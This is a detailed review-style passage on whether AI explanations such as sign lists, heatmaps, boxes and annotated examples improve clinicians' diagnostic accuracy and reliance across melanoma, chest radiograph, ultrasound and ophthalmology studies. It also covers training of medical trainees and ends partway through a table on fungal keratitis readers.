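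The system's warning words, "some evidence", should have made readers more cautious about the AI's diagnosis, but their trust ratings don't show that they were. With the signs displayed, mean trust was 6.95 when the system had strong evidence for at least one sign and 6.96 when it had strong evidence for none. Readers' confidence in their own diagnosis was slightly lower in the uncertain cases, 7.69 against 7.82.

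### When the clinician and the system pick the same signs

In the first round the readers had marked the signs behind their own diagnoses. Chanda and colleagues could therefore measure how far each reader's list matched the system's list for the same spot. They used the Dice coefficient:

overlap = 2 × shared signs / (signs on the reader's list + signs on the system's list)

If a reader picks grey patterns and white lines, and the system lists grey patterns, black dots and irregular vessels, the two lists share one sign. Their overlap is 2 × 1 / (2 + 3) = 0.4, on a scale where identical lists score 1.

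The average overlap between a reader and the system was 0.27. Chanda and colleagues call this strong alignment because it was close to the overlap between two readers looking at the same spot, which was 0.28. Dermatologists rarely gave the same reasons as one another. DR has a published grading scale, but Chanda and colleagues note that no guideline explains how to tell melanoma from nevus and that dermatologists have no single agreed set of terms. This makes it hard to establish whether a listed sign is present, even when a biopsy has settled the diagnosis.

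Dermatologists trusted the system slightly more when its list of signs overlapped more with their own. Chanda and colleagues calculated this only for cases where the dermatologist and the system gave the same diagnosis, because disagreement on its own lowered trust sharply, from 7.55 to 4.8. The correlation was 0.087, where 1 would be a perfect relationship, so overlap accounts for less than 1% of the variation in trust ranks. It was 0.23 for melanomas and −0.1 for nevi, so for nevi trust fell slightly as overlap rose. The researchers suspect this is because many dermatologists disliked "melanoma simulator" as a reason.

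Easy cases, rather than the display, might explain the link between overlap and trust. A textbook melanoma has obvious signs, so the reader and the system will list the same ones, and the reader may trust the diagnosis because the case is easy. The researchers also compared overlap with trust in the second round, when readers had seen only the diagnosis, and found no significant correlation (−0.05). If easy cases explained the link, it should have appeared there too. However, they report this result only for melanomas and nevi together, not for melanomas alone, where the link was strongest. The number of matched melanoma cases is also uncertain, because the paper gives 567 for the melanoma correlation and 366 elsewhere.

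Even a real link would not justify the trust. A dermatologist and the AI could list the same signs because both know what to look for or because both make the same mistake, and the correlation does not show which.

### Following the dermatologists' eyes

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues repeated the comparison with 76 dermatologists and tracked their gaze. Of these, 25 wore a dedicated eye-tracking device, and the other 51 took part online, where software followed their eyes through a webcam. Each dermatologist first diagnosed eight melanomas and eight nevi with the AI's diagnosis shown. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same 16 images with the signs added. There was no round without AI, so the study measures only the effect of adding the signs to the AI's diagnosis.

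Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (P = 0.013), or less than half an additional image classified correctly per reader. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The gain was significant in the webcam group (77.8% to 81.0%) but not in the smaller device group (84.0% to 86.3%).

The researchers had changed the classifier to make it more accurate, which weakened the link between the signs and the diagnosis. The new version has separate outputs for the diagnosis and the signs, so it could also learn from photographs that nobody had annotated. According to the paper, the system no longer reaches its diagnosis by counting signs, and a reader who rejected one of the signs could not work out how the diagnosis would change. The study therefore shows that displaying signs may help readers, but it does not show that the signs need to be the model's actual reasons.

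The eye trackers counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one point. Researchers treat a high count as an indication of mental effort, though it may also reflect interest or more material on the screen.

| Mean fixations per image | AI diagnosis | Diagnosis and signs |
|---|---|---|
| Reader agreed with the AI | 14.2 | 16.7 |
| Reader disagreed with the AI | 19.6 | 22.7 |

Readers looked harder at images where they disagreed with the AI, and they made about one sixth more fixations when the signs were present. Some of these extra fixations must have been on the outlines and the text. When the AI was wrong, the number of fixations did not differ significantly between the two rounds.

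The German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ), where the study's lead researchers work, drew a more favourable conclusion. In its press release, *Explainable artificial intelligence increases the accuracy and endurance of dermatologists*, it claims that the signs reduced effort and fatigue in difficult cases. This seems to rest on a correlation between how many fixations readers made on an image and how much dermatologists disagreed about it, which was weak with the diagnosis alone (0.14) and close to zero with the signs (0.01).

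But the correlation disappeared only when the researchers pooled the two groups, whose trackers recorded very different numbers of fixations. Within each group, the correlation was still 0.13 when the dermatologists saw the signs. In the device group, which had the more precise equipment, this was slightly higher than the 0.11 without the signs. The paper reports no direct measure of fatigue, so the claim about endurance has little support.

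### Do the two studies agree?

One study found a gain of 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant, and the other found a significant gain of 2.8 points. Ranges calculated from the P values run from a loss of about one point to a gain of nearly three for the first study, and from a gain of roughly half a point to a gain of five for the second, so a true benefit of one or two points would fit both results.

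Chanda and colleagues offer three reasons for the larger gain in 2025. Readers no longer had to rate their confidence and trust for every image. The classifier was better, with balanced accuracy on its internal test rising from 81% to 86.5%. The display also showed only the most confident explanation, while the earlier one included weaker signs. This last reason is the most useful for designing displays, because it suggests that a shorter list may work better than a complete one. The better classifier is a less obvious reason, since readers saw its diagnosis in both rounds, though more reliable signs may also have been more persuasive.

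Familiarity may also have contributed. Both studies offered participants credit as collaborators, and more than 30 names appear on both lists, so many of the readers in 2025 had probably used the first system. The overlap also means that the second study is not a fully independent test of the first.

The studies differ on whether experienced readers benefit more. In the 2024 study, readers who rarely used a dermatoscope did worse with the signs than with the diagnosis alone, and those involved in research on dermoscopy gained the most. The correlation between experience and benefit was weak (0.2), and the 2025 study found none. But the 2025 study measured experience in years of dermatology, and someone can spend ten years in the field without using a dermatoscope much.

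Using the same AI diagnosis differently might achieve more than adding signs. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reused answers from the 2024 study to simulate a procedure in which a dermatologist and the AI judge each image separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second dermatologist, who also hasn't seen the AI's diagnosis, decides. This was about three points more accurate than giving dermatologists the AI's diagnosis, whereas adding the signs brought no such improvement. The procedure requires a second reader whenever the first disagrees with the AI, which happened in 22% to 49% of cases across the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues examined.

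### Familiar terms and a wrong diagnosis

A list of signs in terms dermatologists already use could make a mistake more convincing. Suppose the system calls a harmless mole a melanoma because of grey patterns and white lines. A dermatologist who had also noticed the grey patterns may take the match as confirmation and stop looking for reasons to doubt the diagnosis, even though both have made the same error.

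In the 2024 study, readers agreed with the AI's wrong diagnoses 63% of the time when they saw only the diagnosis and 67.9% when they also saw the signs. The difference was not significant, and its confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.2 percentage points to a rise of 10.9. The signs may therefore have done no harm or may have led readers to accept about one more in every ten wrong diagnoses.

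The researchers did not report whether readers followed wrong advice more often when its signs matched their own. Their analysis of overlap and trust pooled cases in which reader and system were both wrong with the correct ones. A proper test would use only the system's wrong diagnoses and compare how often readers followed them when the signs matched their own and when they did not. The 2025 paper does not answer the question either, because it does not report how often readers followed wrong advice in each round.

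The most similar test used text instead of images. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians multiple-choice dermatology questions. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw a language model's answer with cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

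When a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. Physicians who had been wrong adopted the model's correct answer more often when a citation seemed to support it (93 of 121 cases) than when none did (17 of 50).

The physicians decided which citations were supportive, and someone already leaning towards the model's answer might have read a vague source generously, so these figures don't prove that the citations changed anyone's mind. A sign outlined on an image is also easier to check than a medical citation, at least for a dermatologist who can see the spot. But the results make it plausible that the same feature of a display can make readers more likely to accept both correct and wrong advice, and a small change in average accuracy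 could hide both effects.

The timing of the advice may matter too. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of AI explanation on 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. When the AI was wrong, both groups did worse if they had seen its suggestion first. In the assisted rounds of both melanoma studies, readers saw the AI's diagnosis with the image. If they had first written down their own diagnosis and signs, they could have compared their list with the AI's, and an outline around a grey patch would have been less likely to determine what they saw there.

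## Explanations attached to wrong advice: physicians reading chest radiographs

An explanation could be most useful when the AI is wrong, because it might give the reader a reason to reject the advice. The melanoma studies found no clear effect of this kind. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested for this effect on a larger scale, with 457 hospital clinicians and some AI models that they had deliberately biased. Biased advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points alone and by 9.1 points with a heatmap, a difference that may be due to chance. Later experiments with boxes and annotations suggest that these displays mainly make readers more willing to accept advice, which helps when the advice is right.

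### Biased models with and without heatmaps

The clinicians were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read short case descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, whose lungs had suddenly stopped working well enough. Each description included the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest radiograph (X-ray image). The clinicians judged how likely the cause was to be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which narrows the airways.

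Clinicians assessed the first two vignettes without AI, and their baseline accuracy was 73.0%. The next six vignettes included AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the predictions and 226 to also see heatmaps on the radiographs. According to The Hospitalist, the advice in the last vignette came from a hypothetical colleague.

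Unlike an occasional mistake, a systematic bias makes a model wrong about the same kind of patient again and again. For example, a model might have learned to report pneumonia in nearly every patient over 80. A reader could notice this bias if the heatmap highlighted something unrelated to pneumonia.

The table shows the change in accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

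| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the standard model, most of the 4.4-point gain came from the predictions. The heatmaps added 1.5 points, which could easily be chance because the two confidence intervals overlap so much.

Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians struggle to spot biases in AI diagnostic model despite explanatory data* reports that the heatmaps showed the biased models using irrelevant information. This should have revealed the bias, but clinicians' accuracy still fell. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Sarah Jabbour says the difficulty is that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means. They can recognise a highlight outside the lungs as a warning only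 if they know that it marks what influenced the prediction. A clinician could also notice an odd highlight and still be swayed by the prediction. The accuracy figures can't rule this out because they measure only the final judgement.

Jabbour and colleagues estimated that adding heatmaps to biased predictions gave a benefit of 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The heatmaps might therefore have undone nearly two thirds of the harm or made it slightly worse, so these figures are less definite than the paper's conclusion that heatmaps did not mitigate the harm. The study does rule out that they came close to cancelling it.

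The damage from biased advice was also much larger than the gain from good advice. Reweighting the results for a different mix of cases, as with the optometrists, gives a rough break-even point. Without heatmaps, the AI would do more harm than good once the bias affected more than about 20% of cases. With heatmaps, the figure would be about 33%, though the difference between the two figures may be due to chance. The calculation again assumes that readers would keep behaving the same way, but staff who used a biased model for months might begin to notice the bias.

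The vignettes without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison with the baseline. These effects are unlikely to have affected the comparison between clinicians who saw heatmaps and those who did not, because the study assigned heatmaps at random.

### A box on the radiograph or a typical example beside it

A team led by researchers at Johns Hopkins University compared two other kinds of explanation in an experiment published in *Radiology* in November 2024. One group of physicians saw boxes around the parts of the radiograph that supposedly supported the AI's diagnosis. The other group saw a second radiograph, a typical example of that diagnosis, with a note that the AI had found the two images similar.

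The 220 participants were 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, and three quarters of them were residents. Each read eight cases with advice from ChestAId, a fictional tool that the researchers described as comparable to experts. Radiologists had written its advice and prepared both kinds of explanation. The advice was right in six of each participant's cases, chosen at random, and wrong in the other two. Participants opened the radiograph first, then saw the advice and could accept, change or reject it.

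| Advice and explanation | Correct diagnoses | Average time on the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Right, with boxes | 92.8% | 19.0 seconds |
| Right, with a typical example | 85.3% | 22.7 seconds |
| Wrong, with boxes | 23.6% | 19.6 seconds |
| Wrong, with a typical example | 26.1% | 23.5 seconds |

When the advice was right, boxes led to significantly better diagnoses than typical examples did. When the advice was wrong, about three quarters of the diagnoses were wrong with either explanation. The small difference between the two explanations could be chance, but each person saw only two cases with wrong advice, so the experiment had limited power to detect a real difference.

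The advantage of boxes varied between cases. A rib fracture was the hardest diagnosis for physicians to accept, even when ChestAId named it correctly. With a box, 64% gave the right answer, compared with 46% with a typical example. A box is more helpful for finding a patient's fracture than a picture of someone else's broken rib. But when the tool reported pneumonia on a normal radiograph, only 6 of 28 physicians with boxes called the image normal, compared with 11 of 28 with typical examples. Those numbers are too small to prove that the box did harm, though they fit what seems to have happened with heatmaps on healthy eyes in Google's study.

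No group received the advice without an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether boxes were better than no explanation. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* comes closer, because it compared correct advice with and without marks on the radiograph. The researchers also labelled the advice as coming from either an AI or a human radiologist. Physicians were most accurate when the advice came with marks and was labelled as AI, and those who were not radiologists benefited most from the explanations. Because all the advice was correct, marks that only made physicians more likely to follow it would also have raised accuracy.

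### How quickly readers agreed

The Johns Hopkins team tried to measure that kind of obedience with a score they call simple trust. It is how far a physician's final diagnosis agrees with the advice, divided by the time spent considering the advice. A physician who agrees completely after 10 seconds scores 10% per second, and one who takes 25 seconds scores 4% per second. Fast disagreement gives a large negative score, and slow agreement or disagreement gives a score close to zero.

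Boxes produced significantly higher scores than typical examples, both when the advice was right and when it was wrong. The team describes the behaviour as reliance without verification. Response times don't fully support that description, because a reader can check a marked spot faster than they can compare two whole radiographs, so some of the quick agreement may have followed a real check. This objection is weaker for wrong advice, since a proper check should have led to more disagreement.

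The physicians did not seem aware of the effect. The type of explanation did not detectably change their confidence or how useful they found the advice. Paul Yi, one of the study's senior researchers, warned in a Radiological Society of North America press release against relying too heavily on the computer and urged radiologists to watch their own diagnostic habits. That advice is sensible but hard to follow if people don't notice when a display influences them.

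When the advice was correct, boxes helped physicians who were not radiologists only if the tool's stated confidence was high, and helped radiologists only if it was low. The reason for this pattern isn't fully clear because the researchers had made the boxes more precise when the stated confidence was high. A non-radiologist may have responded to the confidence percentage, the tighter box or both.

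### How an explanation can leave an error hidden

In one case in the Johns Hopkins experiment, the patient had pulmonary oedema, an accumulation of fluid in the lungs, but ChestAId reported pneumonia in the left lower lobe. Only 4 of the 24 physicians who saw this wrong advice explained with a box gave the right diagnosis.

The left lower lobe is a reasonable place to look for pneumonia, but fluid can also cloud that part of the lung. A physician who looks inside the box may therefore find a real abnormality, which makes the box appear to confirm the advice. But the box doesn't help the physician tell whether the clouding is due to pneumonia or fluid.

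A classifier can locate a disease fairly well by highlighting where it usually appears, whatever the patient's image shows. Researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad compared heatmaps from four vision-language models with regions that radiologists had marked on chest radiographs. *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that on typical cases the heatmaps were no more accurate than simple templates showing where each finding usually appears. Two of the four models did show that they could locate a finding in the image, but only in cases where it appeared in an unusual place.

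The New Indian Express' *What AI sees in an X-ray may not be what doctors see* adds that the models located disease less well when the researchers withheld the diagnosis. The lead investigator suggests that a model may produce a diagnosis first and then place the heatmap to fit. If so, a wrong diagnosis would come with a highlight where that disease would be expected to appear. This combination would mislead readers most, because the highlight would look like independent support for the diagnosis.

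Neither of the two large experiments directly tests the effect of a sensible location. That would require showing the same wrong diagnosis to all readers, with a sensible highlight for some and an absurd one for others. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues provides a partial answer. Its heatmaps pointed to irrelevant information and still gave no clear protection, which suggests that readers can miss an error even when the highlight is implausible.

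Checking also takes effort. *A review on artificial intelligence for the diagnosis of fractures* summarises experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced over-reliance when they were simpler than the task itself, or when people earned money for correct answers. Explanations as complicated as the task did not help. Confirming a rib fracture inside a box is easier than finding it on the whole radiograph, but deciding whether a cloudy patch is pneumonia takes the same skill with or without the box. In the pneumonia case, a busy physician may find it easier to accept a plausible answer.

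The times from the Johns Hopkins study give only indirect evidence about this step. Physicians spent almost exactly as long on wrong advice as on right advice, so there is no sign that they checked wrong advice more carefully. The researchers did not vary the effort of checking alone, and the physicians earned the same $10 gift card however well they did.

Even a careful check can miss an error if the explanation covers a different part of the reasoning. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* describes interviews with radiologists who used several kinds of explanation for cancer staging (determining how far a cancer has spread). An explanation that marked lesions let them catch mistakes about individual lesions, but not judge how the system used those lesions to determine the stage.

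A physician who wrote "pulmonary oedema" before seeing the AI's advice has to confront the disagreement when the AI reports pneumonia. Without a first opinion, the same physician may look at the radiograph with pneumonia in mind and see clouding that fits. The Johns Hopkins participants looked at the image first but did not have to commit to a diagnosis, so some of them may not have had a firm view. Neither experiment compared readers who had recorded a first diagnosis with readers who had not.

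*Calibrating Reliance*, a 2026 AAAI conference paper, reports on more than 300 medical professionals who gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice, in tasks ranging from knee scans to heart recordings. The advice raised their average accuracy by only two points. Ignoring good advice was more common and did more damage than following bad advice. Giving a diagnosis first may therefore protect readers against wrong advice but also make them reluctant to give up their own wrong answers. The comparison with the chest experiments is only suggestive, because the tasks and systems were different.

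### When ignoring the AI costs more

Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) studied under-reliance more directly in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*. They asked 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees from ten countries to look for bleeding inside the skull on 50 computed tomography (CT) scans. Each person reviewed the same scans in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's prediction, and once with the prediction and annotations on the scan. The order was random, which avoids the main weakness of the first melanoma study.

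Readers tended to reject correct advice when they were uncertain, and doing so lowered their diagnostic performance more than accepting incorrect advice did. Annotations reduced this under-reliance and improved performance and confidence, most of all on difficult scans that showed bleeding. They did not make reading faster. Novices in particular found annotated advice more useful than the prediction alone.

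Whether under-reliance or over-reliance causes more errors depends heavily on how often the AI is right. In the version that *The Lancet Digital Health* published in 2026, the advice was correct for 40 of the 50 scans. Suppose a reader rejects 20% of the correct advice and follows 60% of the incorrect advice. That makes eight errors from under-reliance and six from over-reliance, even though the reader handles bad advice far worse than good. If the AI were right for only 30 of the 50 scans, the same habits would produce six errors from under-reliance and 12 from over-reliance. The finding therefore means that readers using a fairly accurate system make more errors by rejecting its correct answers, because there are many more of them, and not that doctors in general are too suspicious of AI. Jabbour and colleagues used a biased model for half of their AI vignettes, which made harm from following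 advice much easier to see.

The question also had a yes-or-no answer, so every mistake made with AI counts as either rejecting correct advice or following incorrect advice, even if the reader would have made the same mistake without it. These labels alone therefore do not show that the AI caused a mistake, though comparison with the sessions without AI helps to separate the mistakes it caused from the rest.

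The coloured overlay on retinal scans led optometrists to reject correct diagnoses, but the annotations had the opposite effect. This may be because the tasks differ. A reader who agrees that an annotation marks blood inside the skull has answered the question, whereas an optometrist who agrees that a mark is fluid still has to work out what caused it. Annotations probably work best where recognising the sign amounts to making the diagnosis. The Johns Hopkins results are a reason for caution about wrong advice, because a display that makes people accept advice more readily may do so whether or not the advice is correct.

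### Ten readers with different responses

Averages can hide large differences between people. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers, who carry out ultrasound scans, and one trainee obstetrician to estimate how far along pregnancies were from ultrasound images. The participants judged 65 images in each of three stages, first alone, then with an AI model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanation used heatmaps and images to compare parts of the scan with parts of scans used to train the model.

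The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate and to 14.3 with the explanation. Only the first improvement was statistically significant. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the participants would have been more accurate on average if they had always copied its estimate.

Nicolson and colleagues also recorded how often each participant's answer agreed with the model's.

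| Participant | Estimate only | Estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 70% | 73% |
| No. 0 | 49% | 98% |
| No. 1 | 29% | 37% |
| Nos. 4 and 6 | 100% | 100% |
| No. 8 | 97% | 69% |

Average agreement with the model barely changed, but the explanation led one participant to agree with almost all of the model's estimates and another to stop agreeing with nearly a third of them. Two others copied the model throughout, so an explanation could not change their answers.

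To measure reliance more finely, the researchers used the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

The weight is 0 if a sonographer keeps their first estimate and 1 if they adopt the model's. A sonographer who moves from 200 days to 213 after seeing a model estimate of 220 has a weight of 13/20 = 0.65. The average weight was 0.65 with the model's estimate alone and 0.71 with the explanation, which was not a significant difference.

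Nicolson and colleagues also defined appropriate reliance, because relying on a model can make an estimate worse. Participants relied appropriately if they used the model's estimate when it was better than their own, or kept their own when the model's was worse. Without the explanation, 65.8% of responses were appropriate, compared with 69.2% with it, which again was not a significant change. With the explanation, under-reliance was significantly more common than over-reliance. The definition is useful for research, but a perfect score is not a realistic target because nobody reading a new scan knows whose estimate is closer.

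The explanations made participants slightly more confident in their own estimates, but did not increase their trust in the model and may have reduced it. Some participants found the explanations very confusing, and the researchers suspect that the model's comparisons did not match the way sonographers judge an image. Participants were less comfortable with using such a system in their own practice after the study than before.

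Participants who said the explanations had helped them tended to be those who made fewer errors with them. This is more encouraging than the retinal overlay result, where trust rose but accuracy fell. But nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including age, experience and attitude to AI, predicted who would benefit. A hospital therefore could not choose those people in advance, though it could perhaps let staff try the explanations and switch them off.

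With ten participants, a few unusual people can change any of these results. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice may explain some of the changes. Sonographers normally measure the fetus instead of judging its age by eye, so the task was unfamiliar, which probably made them more willing to defer. Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?* supports the general point, describing research in which AI assistance improved some radiologists' performance and worsened others'.

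### What a count of positive studies leaves out

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians had evaluated explanations of medical images. They report that explanations using examples or named concepts improved both clinicians' opinions and measured outcomes in several studies. Heatmaps and similar methods more often improved clinicians' opinions, while their effect on decisions was less clear. They call the evidence methodologically fragile, and rated every study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, regardless of its design.

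*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies of how explanations affected performance. Five reported an improvement, six reported no effect, and in two the explanation made performance worse than AI advice without one. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 53 studies of explanations or displays of uncertainty. Benefits were reported in 38, and some formats caused problems, such as over-reliance, in 22. At least seven studies must have reported both, since these counts add up to 60.

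A study can be positive even if its explanation did harm, so 38 out of 53 does not show that explanations usually help. Suppose physicians score 70% alone, 78% with the AI's diagnosis and 76% with the diagnosis and an explanation. A study that compares only the first and last conditions will report a gain of six points, although the explanation lowered the score by two. Ud Din and colleagues note that studies with a comparison group typically tested clinicians with and without the support of explainable AI. This design can mix the effect of the diagnosis with that of the explanation. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues could be counted as a gain of 4.4 points, although the heatmaps accounted for only 1.5 of them.

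Results also depend on how much of the AI's advice is wrong. A display that gets readers to agree with the AI looks helpful in a study where all the advice is correct, but harmful in one with many errors. Counting each study as one vote is therefore a poor guide to what would happen in a clinic where the AI is wrong for, say, one patient in 20.

Trust is even harder to count, because a rise in trust is good only when the advice is right. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* mentions studies in which explanations of incorrect advice lowered clinicians' trust, which is what a good explanation should do. Counting higher trust as success would mean counting those studies as failures.

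Counting studies also gives a study of ten sonographers the same weight as one of 457 hospital clinicians, and treats a gain of one point like a gain of ten. Small studies often miss modest benefits, so some explanations may have worked in the six studies that found no effect. A better summary would compare the results of explained and unexplained advice within each study, separately for right and wrong advice, and give more weight to more precise results. Many existing studies could not be included because they never tested the advice without the explanation.

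## Teaching trainees and novices to see signs

The physicians who read chest radiographs already knew what pneumonia looks like, so they could use a box or a heatmap to check the AI's diagnosis. A student still has to learn what each sign looks like, what it is called and how it affects the grade. Several studies report that trainees do better while an AI aid is on the screen, but few tested them after removing it. In a 2026 experiment that did, dental students learned no more from AI-marked images than from ordinary ones.

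### What a learner gets from "wrong, grade 2"

Suppose a medical student grades the invented photograph from the first section, which has five microaneurysms, eight blot haemorrhages, hard exudates and a cotton wool spot. The training program numbers the grades from 0 (no DR) to 4 (proliferative). The student answers "grade 1" (mild), and the program displays "wrong, grade 2".

The student now knows that the eye has moderate DR, but not where they went wrong. They may have mistaken the haemorrhages for microaneurysms and overlooked the pale spots, or they may have recognised every sign but forgotten that one haemorrhage is enough for "moderate". They might conclude that 13 red spots mean moderate DR. That rule gives the right answer here, but an eye with 13 microaneurysms and no other signs has only mild DR.

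If the program marks eight spots "haemorrhage" and five "microaneurysm", the student can compare their sizes and edges. Marks on the exudates and the cotton wool spot show what the student missed. A note that the haemorrhages alone rule out "mild" connects the signs to the grade. A heatmap over the same spots would teach much less, because it doesn't name the signs or give the grading rule.

Students also need to see what is normal. A display that marks only lesions leaves a healthy tangle of fine vessels in the nasal quadrant unmarked, so a student who wonders whether it is an intraretinal microvascular abnormality (IRMA) gets no answer. Grading notes also have to match the local rules, since some eyes get different grades on different published scales. Jamison, Cushley and colleagues (2023), in *Grading images for diabetic retinopathy*, advise screening programmes to train new graders in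 the guidelines and classification that they will use.

A student may score well with the marks on the screen only because the marks show where to look. A test without the marks shows what the student has retained. If that test uses new photographs, it also shows whether the student can recognise the sign in another eye or has only memorised the examples.

### Thirteen learners who marked the lesions themselves

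In *Using artificial intelligence reading label system in diabetic retinopathy grading training* (2022), Han, Yu and colleagues taught six first-year ophthalmology residents and seven medical students to grade DR. The learners used a website built for doctors who label photographs to train AI models. It showed each photograph with enhanced versions for reference, and the learners marked the main lesions and chose a grade. The title is misleading, because they never saw an AI's answer.

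The training consisted of eight weekly rounds, each with 65 new photographs. After each round, the learners met to study the correct diagnoses, which three senior consultants had set. The paper describes no expert outlines of the lesions, so learners may have known that a grade was wrong but not which of their marks were wrong.

The table gives the average score in each round.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
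|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Students | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| All 13 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The students improved more than the residents. Between the first four rounds and the last four, their average rose from 0.71 to 0.82, while the residents' rose from 0.77 to 0.81. The residents did best in the third week and finished slightly above where they started, perhaps because some rounds had harder photographs.

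Han and colleagues call the score kappa, which normally measures agreement beyond chance and is 0 for guessing. But they calculated theirs from sensitivity and specificity for detecting any DR, referable DR and severe DR. In every round, the score is within about 0.03 of the plain average across these three categories. A student who tossed a coin would average about 0.5, so the learners' starting score of 0.67 is much closer to guessing than a true kappa of 0.67 would be. The paper also compares the learners with specialists who had scored 0.67 and 0.71 in earlier work. Those specialists read different photographs, so the comparison does not show that eight weeks of training can make a student better than a specialist.

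The learners had most trouble deciding whether an eye had any DR, though their score on this task rose from 0.55 to 0.73. Han and colleagues suspect that the learners confused microaneurysms with flaws in the photographs.

Because every round used new photographs and showed no AI answers, the scores measure unaided reading of new images. But the study had no control group. The learners might have improved just as much from grading 520 photographs without marking lesions, or from the weekly meetings alone. Outside teaching may also have helped the residents, who were attending ophthalmology courses and clinics at the time. It is a less likely explanation for the students' larger gain, because they were not attending these.

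### Learning from heatmaps and from named lesions

In *The effectiveness of artificial intelligence-based automated grading and training system in education*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2022) showed learners the output of an AI system that grades fundus photographs and uses a heatmap to highlight the regions that contributed to each grade. The system shows no heatmap when it finds no disease, to avoid confusing the learner.

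Only two people took the tests, a first-year resident and a medical student. After a lecture on DR, they graded photographs without help. A month later they studied 200 photographs with heatmaps, then graded the test photographs again. The resident's sensitivity for referable DR rose from 91.0% to 97.2%, and the student's from 83.8% to 97.6%, with no loss of specificity for either.

It is hard to tell what they had learned. The paper describes the second test as coming after the training, but its tables label those results "with AI" assistance, so the heatmaps may still have been on the screen. Both tests also used photographs from the same collection, and no one took both tests without the heatmap training in between. Another 120 students used the system but only filled in a questionnaire about it.

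The heatmaps had the weakness described above. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that inexperienced students may struggle to tell different lesions apart when a photograph contains several. The system also grouped moderate and severe DR together, so it could not teach students to distinguish them.

*Artificial intelligence-based pathologic myopia identification system in the ophthalmology residency training program* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of a display that names the lesions. Pathologic myopia is damage to the retina in very short-sighted eyes. The researchers randomly assigned 90 residents to three groups of 30. One group spent 45 minutes exploring an AI platform that gave each photograph a disease category and located and labelled certain lesions, such as cracks in a layer beneath the retina. The other two groups heard 45-minute lectures, each from a different specialist.

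The AI group's average test score rose from 35.3 to 45.7, while the lecture groups gained about one point each. Most of the AI group's gain came from classifying the damage, where its score rose from 7.7 to 14.3. Its score for finding the labelled lesions rose from 12.2 to 15.5.

This is a large effect in a randomised study, but the residents took the same test before and after the session, on the same day, so the result does not show that they could classify new photographs a month later. The AI group also explored a large collection of photographs, each with an answer, while the others listened to a lecture. A collection labelled by specialists might have worked just as well.

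In their systematic review, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Knowledge, Attitude, and Performance*, Najafi, Babaei and colleagues (2025) found only six studies of AI for ophthalmology residents, including those by Han and Fang. All six reported positive results, but the reviewers rated all three randomised trials as low quality.

### Better while the aid is present

A study of fungal keratitis, an infection of the cornea that can cause blindness, gives clearer evidence that less experienced readers gain more from AI help. The main sign is hyphae, the filaments of a fungus, which doctors can see with a microscope that images the living eye. In *The Clinical Value of Explainable Deep Learning for Diagnosing Fungal Keratitis*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2021) asked nine ophthalmologists to look for hyphae in 1,089 images from this kind of microscope.

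Each reader saw a third of the images without help, a third with the AI's probabilities, and a third with both the probabilities and two heatmaps. One heatmap showed the general region, and the other showed fine detail along the filaments. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Readers | No help | AI | AI and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three experts | 96.6% | 96.9% | 97.1% |
| Three competent readers | 91.0% | 94.1% | 94.8% |
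| Three novices | 80.7% | 89.0% | 90.7% |

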